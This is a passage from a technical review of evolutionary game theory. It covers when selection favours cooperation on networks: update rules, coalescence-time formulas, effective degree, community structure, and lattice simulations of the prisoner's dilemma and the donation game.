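Under the imitation rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues, a randomly chosen player either keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, each with a chance proportional to the fitness of the player who holds it. This raises the threshold from k to k + 2. For example, when k = 4 and half the population cooperates, the chosen player and its four neighbours form ten pairs, four between the player and a neighbour and six between two neighbours. A player and its neighbour use different strategies with probability 1/3, and two neighbours of the same player do so with probability 4/9. On average, then, 4/3 of the first four pairs and 8/3 of the other six contain a cooperator and a defector.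 In these mixed pairs, the cooperator's average payoff minus the defector's is −4c when the pair includes the chosen player and b − 4c when it consists of two neighbours. Because the second kind of mixed pair is twice as common, cooperation gains when 2(b − 4c) − 4c is positive, or b > 6c.

| Update rule | Cooperator's payoff minus competing defector's | Selection favours cooperation if N is large and |
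|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | b − ck | b/c > k |
| Imitation | A mixture of b − ck and −ck | b/c > k + 2 |
| Birth-death | −ck | Never |
| Pairwise comparison | −ck | Never |

### Local competition

Related work in biology predates these network models. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton suggested that altruism could evolve if offspring stay near their birthplace, because neighbours would then tend to be relatives. But relatives who stay nearby also compete with each other for space. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, calculated how the two effects balance.

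In the asexual version of the model, there are infinitely many patches, each with m breeding females. An altruist gives up c daughters, and her help produces b extra daughters on her patch, shared equally among all m females, including herself. Each daughter then leaves for a distant patch with probability t. The mothers die, and the daughters on each patch compete for its m places.

Let R be the average relatedness of a female to the daughters born on her patch, her own included, and let y = (1 − t)² be the probability that two given daughters both stay. The altruist loses c daughters with relatedness 1 and gains b daughters with average relatedness R. The b − c extra daughters also push out others, some of them relatives, which costs y(b − c)R. The net effect is

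−c + bR − y(b − c)R

R itself depends on y. Two daughters on a patch have the same mother with probability 1/m, and otherwise they are related only if both of their mothers were born there:

R = 1/m + (1 − 1/m)yR

Substituting this into the net effect removes both y and R and leaves the condition b/m > c. Altruism therefore spreads only when the altruist's own share of the benefit exceeds her cost, which means she makes no net sacrifice.

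| Daughters who leave (m = 4) | Relatedness R | Altruism spreads if |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | b > 4c |
| 50% | 0.31 | b > 4c |
| 10% | 0.64 | b > 4c |

Staying at home more than doubles relatedness in this example but does not change the threshold. *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment*, a second paper by Taylor, extended the cancellation to plants on a lattice that scatter seeds in any fixed pattern. There, the help a plant gives to others has no effect on selection, however closely related they are to it.

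Death-birth updating can favour helping where birth-death updating does not. *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations* (Grafen and Archetti, 2008) attributes this difference to which players lose offspring when another player is helped. The population size is fixed, so when one player has more offspring, others must have fewer. Under birth-death, the recipient's extra offspring take places from the recipient's neighbours, including the helper. Under death-birth, the recipient competes for an empty place with the neighbours of its own neighbours, who are on average no more closely related to the helper than the recipient is.

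When players die one at a time, competition among the recipient's immediate neighbours exactly cancels the gain from helping kin, and any wider competition leaves a surplus. When the whole population dies at once, as in Taylor's models, competition has to reach one step further to cancel the gain, and in those models it reaches exactly that far. The outcome therefore depends on how far the losses spread, and the order of birth and death matters only because it affects this. In a large population with death-birth updating, the surplus is b/k for each neighbour helped. Cooperation is favoured when this exceeds the cost c, which gives b/c > k again, this time without pair approximation.

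The two explanations also show why assortment alone is a poor guide to whether selection favours cooperation on networks. In Grafen's 1979 model, cooperators do better when sb > c. With s = 1/(k − 1), this means b/c must exceed k − 1, whereas the death-birth threshold is k. If k = 4, b = 3.5, c = 1 and half the population cooperates, the average cooperator earns 5.33 and the average defector 4.67, yet selection under death-birth opposes cooperation because 3.5 is less than 4. Under birth-death, selection opposes cooperation however large b is. With b = 10, the average cooperator earns 22.7 against the average defector's 13.3 and reproduces more often, but two-thirds of its offspring replace other cooperators and so don't increase the number of cooperators.

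Taylor's cancellation also depends on its assumptions. If a rich patch can grow to hold more breeders, the extra offspring need not displace relatives, though no patch can grow forever. The timing of help matters too. If each mother has ten daughters who help each other before they disperse, the altruist's own share of the benefit has to be only a tenth of the cost. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* lists other models in which the cancellation fails, including ones where relatives migrate together, groups expand into empty sites, or altruists disperse less than cheats.

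### Starting from any arrangement

All these results assume a single cooperator starting in a random place. But migration could bring in several at once, and someone promoting cooperation could choose where to put them. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) gives the chance that cooperators take over from any starting arrangement under weak selection. With n cooperators at the start, selection favours cooperation if that chance exceeds the neutral baseline, n/N.

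Under birth-death, it never does, from any arrangement. Under death-birth, the critical ratio is

(b/c)* = k[Nx(1 − x) − u] / [Nx(1 − x) − ku − kv]

where x = n/N is the starting fraction of cooperators. To find u, pick a random player and then one of its neighbours: u is the probability that the player cooperates and the neighbour defects. To find v, pick a random player and draw one of its neighbours twice, independently: v is the probability that the first draw is a cooperator and the second a defector. If the bottom line is zero or negative, no benefit is enough. Anyone who knows the network can count u and v directly, without simulating anything.

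If n cooperators start in random places, the critical ratio is the same as for one cooperator, whatever n is. Specific placements can raise or lower it. With k = 4 and N = 20, one cooperator needs b/c above 6. Adding a second one next to it lowers this to 5.75 if the two have no neighbour in common, while adding one three or more steps away raises it to 6.18. On a 12-player network with k = 3, the worst arrangement is three cooperators that are each at least three steps from the others, which needs a ratio of 6, compared with 5 for a lone cooperator.

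Extra cooperators can even make the goal unreachable. On one network with nine players and k = 4, a lone cooperator needs a ratio of 28, but certain arrangements with more cooperators have no finite threshold. On another small network, no ratio is high enough for a lone cooperator, but one larger group succeeds above 42.

Since u and v cannot be negative, the formula always gives a threshold above k. The ratio b/c must therefore exceed k for every starting arrangement on every regular network, and careful placement of cooperators can only bring the threshold closer to k.

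### How accurate the approximation is

Ohtsuki and colleagues tested their rule with a million simulated runs for each setting, at δ = 0.01, on rings, lattices, and random regular, random and scale-free networks. The simulated thresholds were somewhat above k and moved closer to it when N rose from 100 to 500. The exact formula explains this on the regular networks, giving a threshold of 12.25 for k = 10 and N = 100. The fit was worst on random and scale-free networks with an average degree of 10. The exact formula does not apply to these networks because their players differ in degree.

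The approximation is also slightly inaccurate about how much selection helps cooperators. With N = 100, k = 4, b = 8, c = 1 and δ = 0.001, it puts a lone cooperator's chance of taking over at 1.20%, compared with the exact weak-selection value of 1.17% and the neutral baseline of 1%.

The exact condition works even when selection is not extremely weak. Taylor, Day and Wild ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of N from 6 to 20 and b/c from 1 to 10, with k = 3 and a cost of 10% of baseline fitness. The formula separated the cases in which cooperation's fixation probability exceeded 1/N from those in which it did not. It predicts no finite threshold for b/c at N = 6 and a threshold of 3.86 at N = 20, so the simple rule b/c > 3 would have been badly wrong.

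The assumption of no triangles does not affect the threshold in the donation game, because clustering does not appear in the exact condition. A lattice with eight neighbours per player and a clustering of 3/7 therefore has the same threshold as a random regular network with k = 8 and almost no triangles. In games among larger groups, clustering can matter. According to Wang and colleagues, the exact condition for public goods games on regular networks depends on clustering, which pair approximation misses. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, found that the approximation matched simulations of multiplayer games on rings and random regular networks but differed systematically from them on other networks.

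Chen, McAvoy and Nowak proved that if N exceeds 4k² + 1, the critical ratio differs from k by at most k(2k + 1)/(√(N − 1) − 2k) on any regular network, wherever the cooperators start. With k = 4, this bound is below 0.4 at N = 10,000 but about 18 at N = 100, which is too large to be useful. The actual error can be much smaller than the bound. For a lone cooperator in a population of 100, it is 0.26.

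## Exact conditions for cooperation on any network

The rule b/c > k assumes that everyone has the same number of neighbours, which is true of few real networks. With k replaced by the average degree, the rule only roughly matched the simulations of Ohtsuki and colleagues. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013) used a more careful approximation in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* and also found that b/c must exceed the average degree if cooperators incur a cost c for each neighbour they help. If a cooperator instead incurs c once and divides a single benefit b among its neighbours, their threshold for b/c is the harmonic mean of the degrees, which is lower than the average.

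*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives a method for calculating the critical ratio without approximating the network. The method works for any connected network under death-birth updating and weak selection, even if some links are stronger than others.

### Tracing strategies back to their source

In this model, every link has a weight that determines how often two players play the game and how likely each is to fill the other's place after a death. A player's payoff is the average over its games, not the total. A cooperator therefore loses c however many neighbours it has, and gains b times the share of its games that are with cooperators.

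If payoffs have no effect, every player's strategy came from a neighbour, who got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. Traced back in time, the source of a strategy moves over the network as a random walk, following each link with a probability proportional to its weight. If the walks from two players have met, their strategies have the same source and are therefore the same.

The coalescence time τ_ij is the expected number of steps until random walks starting from players i and j meet, when one of the two walks, chosen at random, moves at each step. Allen and colleagues proved that if one cooperator starts in a random place among defectors, τ_ij is also the expected number of death-birth steps during which i and j have different strategies before one strategy takes over.

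The calculation goes as follows.

1. For each pair of different players, write down the equation τ_ij = 1 + ½ Σ_k (p_ik τ_kj + p_jk τ_ik), where p_ik is the probability that a walk at i moves to k. The 1 counts the next step, and the sum is the average coalescence time after it. For a single player, τ_ii = 0.
2. Solve these equations together. They are linear, and there are N(N − 1)/2 of them, or 4,950 for 100 players.
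3. Pick a player with a chance proportional to the total weight of its links, and take a random walk of n steps from there. The average coalescence time between the two ends of such a walk is t_n. Calculate t_1, t_2 and t_3.
4. The critical ratio is (b/c)* = t_2/(t_3 − t_1).

The last formula comes from comparing a cooperator with its competitors. When a player dies, its neighbours compete for the place, and any two of them are two steps apart. Selection therefore favours cooperation if a cooperator earns more on average than a player two steps away. Let T be the expected length of the whole process. The condition is

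−cT + b(T − t_1) > −c(T − t_2) + b(T − t_3)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −cT | The cooperator pays the cost the whole time |
| b(T − t_1) | It receives help while its neighbour, one step away, also cooperates |
| −c(T − t_2) | The competitor, two steps away, pays the cost only while it cooperates |
| b(T − t_3) | The competitor receives help while its own neighbour, three steps from the cooperator, cooperates |

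T cancels, which leaves b(t_3 − t_1) > c t_2. Here t_2 is the time during which the cooperator pays the cost and its competitor does not, and t_3 − t_1 is the extra time during which the cooperator has a cooperating neighbour. If t_3 equals t_1, the cooperator gets no extra help, and no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. If t_3 is smaller than t_1, the critical ratio is negative, so selection opposes all costly help and favours spite if the harm is large enough.

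The same quantities give the size of the effect. A lone cooperator in a random place takes over with probability

ρ_C ≈ 1/N + (δ/2N)[b(t_3 − t_1) − c t_2]

The baseline 1/N is an average over starting positions. When payoffs have no effect, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over the network is proportional to the total weight of its links. In a star with three leaves, this chance is 1/2 for the hub and 1/6 for each leaf. Li and colleagues found the same dependence on degree in simulations of random and scale-free networks.

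The formula is exact only as δ approaches zero. Allen and colleagues tested it on four irregular networks of 100 players, with half a million simulated runs per network and a cost of 2.5% of baseline fitness. They chose this cost because an earlier experiment had measured it for a cooperative behaviour in yeast. The predicted thresholds remained accurate.

### Working the formula by hand

On a complete network, two walks at different players meet at the next step with probability 1/(N − 1), because whichever walk moves has N − 1 places to go. The expected meeting time is therefore N − 1 for every pair. A one-step walk always ends at a different player, so t_1 = N − 1. A two-step walk returns to its start with probability 1/(N − 1), so

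t_2 = (N − 1)[1 − 1/(N − 1)] = N − 2

A three-step walk is back at its start if it was elsewhere after two steps and then moved to the right player. The probability of this is (N − 2)/(N − 1)², so

t_3 = (N − 1) − (N − 2)/(N − 1)

The difference t_3 − t_1 is −(N − 2)/(N − 1), and dividing t_2 by it gives

(b/c)* = −(N − 1)

Selection therefore never favours cooperation on this network, which agrees with the earlier result for a well-mixed population. For a triangle, t_1 = 2, t_2 = 1 and t_3 = 1.5, so the ratio is −2, as Allen and colleagues report.

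On a star, every walk alternates between the hub and a leaf, so walks of one and three steps both have the hub at one end and a leaf at the other. Since all leaves are equivalent, t_3 = t_1 and the critical ratio is infinite. In the game, when a leaf dies, only the hub can fill its place, so there is no competition. When the hub dies, the leaves compete, but all of them received the same help from the hub, their only neighbour. Cooperating leaves therefore differ from defecting leaves only in having paid the cost of cooperating.

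Four players in a line, A–B–C–D, are the smallest network on which selection can favour cooperation. Solving the equations gives the following coalescence times.

- A and B, or C and D: 15/7
- B and C: 23/7
- A and C, or B and D: 32/7
- A and D: 39/7

Averaging over walks gives t_1 = 53/21, t_2 = 32/21 and t_3 = 61/21, so the critical ratio is 32/(61 − 53) = 4. The table compares the line with three other ways of linking four players.

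| Four players | t_1 | t_2 | t_3 | (b/c)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2.52 | 1.52 | 2.90 | 4 |
| Star | 2 | 1 | 2 | Infinite |
| Ring | 3 | 2 | 3 | Infinite |
| Complete | 3 | 2 | 2.33 | −3 |

Adding a link between the two ends of the line turns it into a ring, where no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation. The two remaining connected networks of four players also have negative ratios.

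### Random networks and graph surgery

Because the equations are linear, a computer can solve them for many networks. Allen and colleagues calculated the critical ratio for 1.3 million unweighted random networks of 100 to 150 players, generated by ten standard methods that include small-world and scale-free networks. The ratio was positive for 71% of them, which means that selection favours cooperation if the benefit is large enough. This percentage depends on the methods and on how many links each one added, so it is not an estimate for real networks. The ratio tended to be higher when players had more links on average, and on the densest networks selection could not favour cooperation, however large the benefit.

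Every positive critical ratio in this collection exceeded the network's average degree, so the rule b/c > k was too lenient for irregular networks. An earlier approximation replaced k with the average degree of a neighbour, which gave reasonable results for many networks but left a wide spread. No formula based on degrees alone can be exact for this model, because some six-player networks have identical lists of degrees but different critical ratios.

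The same calculation for every connected network of up to seven players shows that small populations are less hospitable to cooperation.

| Players | Connected networks | With a positive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 (17%) |
| 5 | 21 | 7 (33%) |
| 6 | 112 | 43 (38%) |
| 7 | 853 | 400 (47%) |

All these results assume that every player is equally likely to reconsider its strategy at any time. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* (2024) drops this assumption. With equal update rates, scale-free networks had the highest critical ratio of four common network types and lattices had the lowest. When each player's update rate was inversely proportional to its degree, so that hubs rarely changed strategy, the order reversed, and the critical ratio could fall below the average degree.

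Small changes to a network can also make a large difference to cooperation. Allen and colleagues call such deliberate changes "graph surgery", and most of their examples start from a star network. The ratios below are for stars with many leaves.

| Change to the star | (b/c)* |
|---|---|
| None | Infinite |
| Link the leaves in pairs (a "ceiling fan") | 8 |
| Link the leaves in a ring around the hub (a wheel) | 7.7 |
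| Link a leaf of one star to the hub of another | 3 |
| Link a leaf of one star to a leaf of another | 2.8 |
| Link the hubs of two stars | 2.5 |
| Link the hubs of m stars to each other | (3m − 1)/(2m − 2) |

The last formula gives 2 for three stars and 1.61 for ten, and it approaches 1.5 as the number of stars grows. Cooperation can therefore evolve at a benefit-to-cost ratio below the network's average degree, which is about 2.

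A link between two hubs helps cooperation because it makes whole stars compete, which cannot happen in a single star. When a leaf dies, its replacement always takes the hub's strategy, or almost always if the leaf also has a link elsewhere, so most leaves soon match their hub. When one hub dies, its leaves compete with the other hub to fill its place. A cooperating hub surrounded by cooperating leaves has earned close to b − c, while the leaves of a defecting hub have earned nothing or less. The cooperating star therefore has a better chance of taking over the defecting one than the reverse.

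The ratio also depends on the number of leaves. Two stars with one leaf each, joined at the hubs, form a line of four players, with a ratio of 4. With ten leaves each, the ratio is 2.7. A ceiling fan with two leaves is a triangle, which has a negative ratio. The ratio is still negative with four leaves, but it is 58 with six and 8.4 with a hundred.

These low thresholds depend on averaging payoffs. A cooperating hub with 100 leaves gives b to each of them, but its own average payoff falls by only c. If fitness depended on total payoffs, the hub's payoff would fall by 100c, and it would also gain b from each leaf that cooperated. Allen and colleagues derived a separate formula for total payoffs.

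### Networks of people and animals

The same method works for recorded networks, and Allen and colleagues used it to calculate the ratio for three large networks of people. The last column below uses the average degree in the exact formula for regular networks, as if everyone had the same number of neighbours.

| Network | Players | Average degree | (b/c)* | If all degrees were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
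| Family, friends and co-workers in the Framingham Heart Study, 1971 | 5,253 | 6.5 | 7.96 | 6.5 |
| Facebook friends | 4,039 | 43.7 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Co-authors in general relativity and quantum cosmology | 4,159 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The Framingham and co-authorship networks have the same average degree, but the benefit-to-cost threshold for cooperation is a fifth higher in the Framingham network. The co-authorship network is almost as favourable to cooperation as a regular network with the same number of links. In the Facebook network, cooperation is favoured only if the benefit to others is nearly fifty times the cost to the cooperator.

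These numbers come from a model played on a recorded network, and they depend heavily on what counts as a link. All three calculations treat close friends and distant contacts alike. In data on Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses, counting every pair of animals ever seen together makes both networks so dense that they behave like well-mixed populations. But when Allen and colleagues gave full weight to pairs that associated more often than chance would predict, and very little weight to the rest, both networks could support cooperation.

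### Why strong ties help

Suppose a player picks one of its neighbours at random, with stronger links more likely, and that neighbour then picks one of its own neighbours in the same way. Let p be the probability that the neighbour picks the first player back. On an unweighted network where every player has k neighbours, p = 1/k. In a large population where each player interacts mainly with a small part of the population, the critical ratio is 1/p̄, where p̄ is a weighted average of p over all players. Cooperation therefore evolves most easily when neighbours tend to pick each other.

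In a large network where each player has four neighbours, three with links of weight 1 and one with a link of weight w, the threshold is (w + 3)²/(w² + 3).

| Weight w of the strongest link | Share of games with that partner | (b/c)* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 |
| 10 | 77% | 1.64 |
| 100 | 97% | 1.06 |

The threshold falls from 4 almost to 1, although nobody has gained or lost a neighbour. It cannot go below 1 on any network, because selection cannot favour an act whose cost exceeds its benefit.

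Strong ties can make cooperation possible even on a complete network. With 100 players, all linked, each player needs one partner whose link is more than 12 times as strong as the others, so that this partner accounts for more than about 11% of the player's games. The critical ratio is 4.2 if the partner accounts for half the games and 1.24 if the partner accounts for 90%.

Stable partnerships help cooperation in this model because partners tend to copy each other's strategies, so the strong tie has to be a tie for copying as well as for playing. Allen and colleagues extended their formula to players who play on one network and copy on another. If everyone plays only with one permanent partner but empty places are filled by copying from the whole population, the extended formula gives a critical ratio of −(N − 1), the same as in a well-mixed population with no lasting partnerships. A cooperator's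 partner is then no more likely to cooperate than anyone else.

### Effective degree

In their 2019 paper on isothermal graphs, where the links of every player add up to the same total weight, Allen and colleagues condensed all this into one number. One can think of the weights as shares of each player's time. The Simpson degree of a player is

κ = 1/(sum of the squared shares)

A player who divides their time equally among k neighbours has κ = k. A player who spends half their time with one friend and 1% with each of 50 acquaintances has 51 neighbours, but κ = 1/(0.5² + 50 × 0.01²) ≈ 3.9.

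The effective degree of a network is a weighted harmonic mean of the players' Simpson degrees. Each player's weight is its remeeting time, the expected time until two random walks that start from that player meet again. The effective degree replaces k in the exact condition for regular networks, so on a large network selection favours cooperation if b/c exceeds the effective degree. If the effective degree is at least N/2, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation.

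Small values dominate a harmonic mean, so a few players with very many contacts do little to hinder cooperation. In one 30-player network, built so that new links favoured players who already had many, the average number of neighbours was 5.6 but the effective degree was 2.47. In simulated networks of 200 and 400 players, Allen and colleagues found that the ordinary harmonic mean of the Simpson degrees was usually the best simple estimate of the effective degree. Calculating it requires knowing how people divide their time among their contacts, but not the coalescence times.

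The clearest example has two islands of equal size with extremely weak links between them. On one, the players form a ring, and on the other, everyone is linked to everyone else. With 50 players on each, the Simpson degrees are 2 and 49. Their average is 25.5, but their harmonic mean, which is the effective degree, is 3.84, giving a critical ratio of 4.08 for the whole population. The fully linked island could never support cooperation by itself, but the ring supports it strongly enough that cooperation can win on both. As the islands grow, the effective degree approaches 4, while the average degree increases without limit. If the ring is made up of close pairs and is much larger than the other island, the effective degree can approach 1.

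### Separate communities

Dividing a population into communities has a similar effect if the communities are small. Allen and colleagues considered islands of equal size, with links between all players on the same island and much weaker links between islands. The table gives the critical ratio for 100 players in the limit where the links between islands become vanishingly weak.

| Islands | Players on each | (b/c)* |
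|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 2,401 |
| 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 4.26 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 |

Twenty islands of five have exactly the same threshold as a regular network with k = 4, because each player has four relevant neighbours. Splitting the population in two makes cooperation possible in principle, but only if the benefit is extremely large.

Links between islands raise the threshold quickly, because each player has so many outsiders to play against. With 20 islands of five and outside links 1% as strong as those inside, 19% of a player's games are with outsiders and the threshold ratio is 6.8. With outside links at 5% strength, outsiders account for 54% of games and the ratio is 28. At 10% strength, they account for 70% and the ratio is 137.

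Unequal islands are worse for cooperation than equal ones, at least in the cases that Allen and colleagues could solve. For two nearly separate islands, the critical ratio rises from 2,401 with 50 players on each to about 6,700 with 54 and 46. With 55 and 45, no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation. Allen and colleagues conjecture that equal islands with hardly any migration are always best for cooperation. A strategy also takes a long time to spread between very weakly linked islands, and the critical ratio does not reflect this delay.

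### Other games: the structure coefficient

The critical ratio is also enough to compare two strategies in any other game between two players. Under weak selection, A takes over more easily than B when

σ·AA + AB > BA + σ·BB

where AB is the payoff of an A-player against a B-player, as before, and σ is the structure coefficient. It measures how much more the payoffs between players with the same strategy count than the payoffs between players with different strategies. On any network,

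σ = (t_2 + t_3 − t_1)/(t_1 + t_2 − t_3)

or, in terms of the critical ratio, σ = [(b/c)* + 1]/[(b/c)* − 1]. For a complete network this gives (N − 2)/N, the value for a well-mixed population. A star has σ = 1, a large regular network with k = 4 has 5/3, and a large pair of stars joined at the hubs has 7/3.

For tit-for-tat against constant defection over n rounds, with the same payoffs as before, the condition becomes n > 2.5/σ. The Framingham network has σ = 1.29, so tit-for-tat does better than constant defection if the game lasts at least two rounds. The Facebook network has σ = 1.04 and requires at least three rounds, as does a large well-mixed population. A network with a very high critical ratio in the donation game therefore has about the same effect as no structure at all, and players who meet repeatedly can still sustain cooperation by reciprocating.

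### A low threshold and a large effect are different things

Selection can favor cooperation more strongly on a network with a higher critical ratio. McAvoy and Allen (2019) showed this in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* by comparing two networks of 50 players with b = 10 and c = 1, using total payoffs. Both networks had critical ratios below 10, but selection raised a lone cooperator's chance of taking over by more on the network with the higher ratio.

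The fixation formula shows how this can happen. The change in a cooperator's chances is proportional to b(t_3 − t_1) − c t_2, which is linear in b. The critical ratio determines where this line crosses zero, but not its slope. The table gives a lone cooperator's chance of taking over in two networks of 22 players, with c = 1 and δ = 0.01. The first network is two stars with ten leaves each, joined at the hubs, and has a threshold of 2.67. The second is a regular network with k = 3 and a threshold of 3.75. The baseline chance is 4.55%.

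| Benefit b | Joined stars | Regular network, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.56% | 4.45% |
| 5 | 4.63% | 4.70% |
| 10 | 4.80% | 5.30% |

At b = 3, selection favours cooperation only on the joined stars. Above b = 4.2, the regular network helps cooperators more, and at b = 10 it raises a cooperator's chances three times as much as the joined stars do. This is because strategies spread quickly through hubs, so players soon share the same one. On the joined stars, a player and its competitor have different strategies for an average of only 4.1 steps, compared with 20 on the regular network. Payoffs therefore have less time to affect the outcome, whether they favour or oppose cooperation. Li and colleagues likewise found that unequal degrees weaken the effect of selection, bringing fixation probabilities closer to their neutral values.

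The threshold matters when the benefit is barely larger than the cost, because only a network with a low threshold then favors cooperation. Once b/c is above the threshold, the relevant measure is how much the network raises a cooperator's chances.

### Cooperation at any selection strength

The results so far in this section assume weak selection. Without that assumption, calculating the outcome on a given network is much harder, but one can still ask whether any network would favour cooperation. Earlier work had left this question open for medium and strong selection when b/c is between 1 and 2. In *Promoters of cooperation in evolutionary games*, Svoboda and Chatterjee (2025) proved that for every selection strength and every b/c above 1, there is a network that promotes cooperation.

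The proof is constructive, so it shows how to build the networks. Each one works for a range of benefits and selection strengths. In simulations of small populations, these networks also promoted cooperation better than the standard ones.

The reported previous limit for weak selection is 1.5, the value for many stars joined at their hubs. The weighted networks of Allen and colleagues had already come arbitrarily close to 1, so the larger advance is for medium and strong selection. The proof shows that a suitable network can overcome even the exponentially small chances of a lone cooperator in a large well-mixed population, but not that such networks are common or that populations tend to form them.

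## Simulations on lattices when payoffs weigh heavily

The exact results so far assume that payoffs barely influence who copies whom. In Nowak and May's 1992 model, by contrast, payoffs determine every change of strategy, and chance enters only through the starting arrangement.

### Nowak and May's lattice

Each player on a square lattice plays with its eight nearest neighbours and, in many runs, also with itself. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T from a cooperator, and every other payoff is 0. T, the temptation to defect, is usually above 1. Unlike in the donation game, a cooperator who meets a defector loses nothing. Players add up their payoffs, then all simultaneously copy whoever earned the most in their neighbourhood, themselves included. This rule is known as unconditional imitation.

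Whether cooperators survive depends on the shape of their clusters. One example is a straight front between cooperators and defectors, without self-play.

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator behind the front | 8 | 8 |
| Cooperator at the front | 5 | 5 |
| Defector at the front | 3 | 3T |
| Defector behind the front | 0 | 0 |

A defector at the front earns 3T and copies the cooperator beside it, which earns 5, if 5 is more than 3T. The cooperators therefore advance when T is below 5/3. A cooperator at the front also has a cooperating neighbour that earns 8, so it keeps cooperating until 3T exceeds 8. When T is between 5/3 and 8/3, the front does not move.

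Small clusters need an interior for the same reason. A lone cooperator earns nothing and disappears at the first step. In a 2 × 2 block each cooperator earns 3, and some defectors next to it earn 2T, so the block vanishes when T is above 3/2. In a 3 × 3 block the middle player earns 8. The other eight earn 3 or 5, but they all have the middle player as a neighbour and copy it, so the block, if isolated, survives up to T = 8/3.

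A defector on a corner that juts into the cooperators' territory has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5T, more than any cooperator can earn once T exceeds 8/5. When T is between 8/5 and 5/3, defectors therefore advance from corners while cooperators advance along straight fronts. Szabó and Fáth describe a lasting balance between cooperators and defectors in this range, with a share of cooperators that hardly depends on the starting mix.

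At lower values of T the pattern usually stops changing or cycles, and the final share of cooperators does depend on the start. A lone defector among cooperators earns 8T, so all eight neighbours copy it. The nine defectors then mostly meet each other, and if T is below 7/5 the group shrinks back to one within two steps.

### Random updating and noise

Straight fronts survive in this model because everyone updates at once and nobody makes mistakes. In 1993 Huberman and Glance let players update one at a time, and cooperation disappeared at one value of T that Nowak and May had studied. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied that cooperation persists in many other settings. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, compared simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating across a wide range of games and update rules. The order of updating rarely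 mattered. The main exception was unconditional imitation in a small group of games with T above 5/3, including the one Huberman and Glance used.

*Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (Szabó and Tőke, 1998) made the copying itself random. It used the pairwise comparison rule, which physicists call the Fermi rule, with total payoffs. Physicists replace the selection strength δ with its inverse, the noise K = 1/δ. A player copies a neighbour who earned 1 less in about one of every 22,000 comparisons at K = 0.1, and in about 12% of comparisons at K = 0.5.

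With four neighbours and self-play, cooperators died out above T = 1.847 at K = 0.1 and above T = 1.664 at K = 0.5. Much of this resilience comes from self-play, since a cooperator always earns 1 from itself. Szabó and Fáth report that without self-play, cooperators on the same lattice die out above T = 1.073 at K = 0.4. Random copying roughens the fronts, which favours defectors. With eight neighbours and self-play, cooperators in the deterministic model can advance along straight fronts up to T = 2. With random copying, Szabó and Tőke found that the cooperators' extinction threshold was below T = 1.4 at all three noise levels they tried.

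However, less noise does not always help cooperators. On the four-neighbour lattice without self-play, the critical value of T falls to 1 as K approaches zero and as K becomes very large. At T = 1.03, cooperators survive only if K is between 0.084 and 1.15.

On networks with enough triangles, however, cooperators survive even when the noise approaches zero. Suppose each player belongs to two triangles, and neighbouring triangles share only a corner. Three cooperators in one triangle earn 2 each. A defector next to one of them earns T, so it will probably copy that cooperator. The remaining defector in the triangle they share now has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2T, while the cooperator at the shared corner earns 3. If T is below 3/2, the remaining defector will probably switch too, which completes a second triangle of cooperators. Cooperation cannot spread this way on a four-neighbour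 square lattice, which has no triangles. Under weak selection, by contrast, triangles made no difference to the donation game's threshold on regular networks.

### Phase transitions in the donation game

Hauert and Szabó (2025), in *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices*, simulated the donation game with the Fermi rule on a lattice where each site has four neighbours. They measured payoffs in units of b and summed them over all neighbours. At K = 0.1, cooperators survived only when c/b was below 0.0211, or b/c above about 47. On the same lattice, the death-birth threshold for b/c under weak selection is about 4.

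The noise level most favourable to cooperators was about K = 0.3. As K grew very large, the range of costs at which cooperators survived shrank to zero. This agrees with the earlier result that pairwise comparison never favours cooperation under weak selection.

Defectors can also persist when c is negative, which means that helping benefits the helper and defecting is an act of spite. At K = 0.1, they persisted until c/b fell below −0.069.

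Both limits are phase transitions, where the long-run state changes from coexistence to a single strategy. Close to the upper limit, the share of cooperators is proportional to the distance from the limit raised to the power 0.58, so halving the distance cuts the share by about a third. Models of epidemics that are close to dying out follow the same law, which physicists call directed percolation. In both cases, the remaining cooperators or infections form small clusters that move, split, merge and vanish, and they cannot reappear once the last cluster is gone.

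The threshold is hard to measure because colonies of cooperators are few and change slowly near it. On a small lattice, the last colony can die out by chance at a cost of cooperation that cooperators would survive on a larger lattice. Hauert and Szabó needed lattices more than 1,000 players wide and runs of more than a million generations.

They also had players copy only their four diagonal neighbours while still playing with their four nearest neighbours. If the lattice is coloured like a chessboard, players then play only with the other colour and copy only their own. At K = 0.5, cooperators survived up to c/b = 0.041. Below c/b = 0.0074, cooperators became more common on one colour than on the other, so players on the second colour earned more on average. Below 0.0018, one colour usually ended up all cooperators and the other all defectors. The rules are the same for both colours, so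 which one cooperates depends only on the starting arrangement and chance.

### Why lattices can reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Getting home is worth b to each, and clearing the road costs c, which they split if both shovel. A driver who shovels alone earns b − c, which is better than staying stuck, so the best reply is to do the opposite of the other driver. With b = 1.6 and c = 1.2, each driver earns 1.0 if both shovel and 0 if neither does. If only one shovels, that driver earns 0.4 and the other earns 1.6.

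| | Partner shovels | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Shovel | 1 | 0.4 |
| Do not shovel | 1.6 | 0 |

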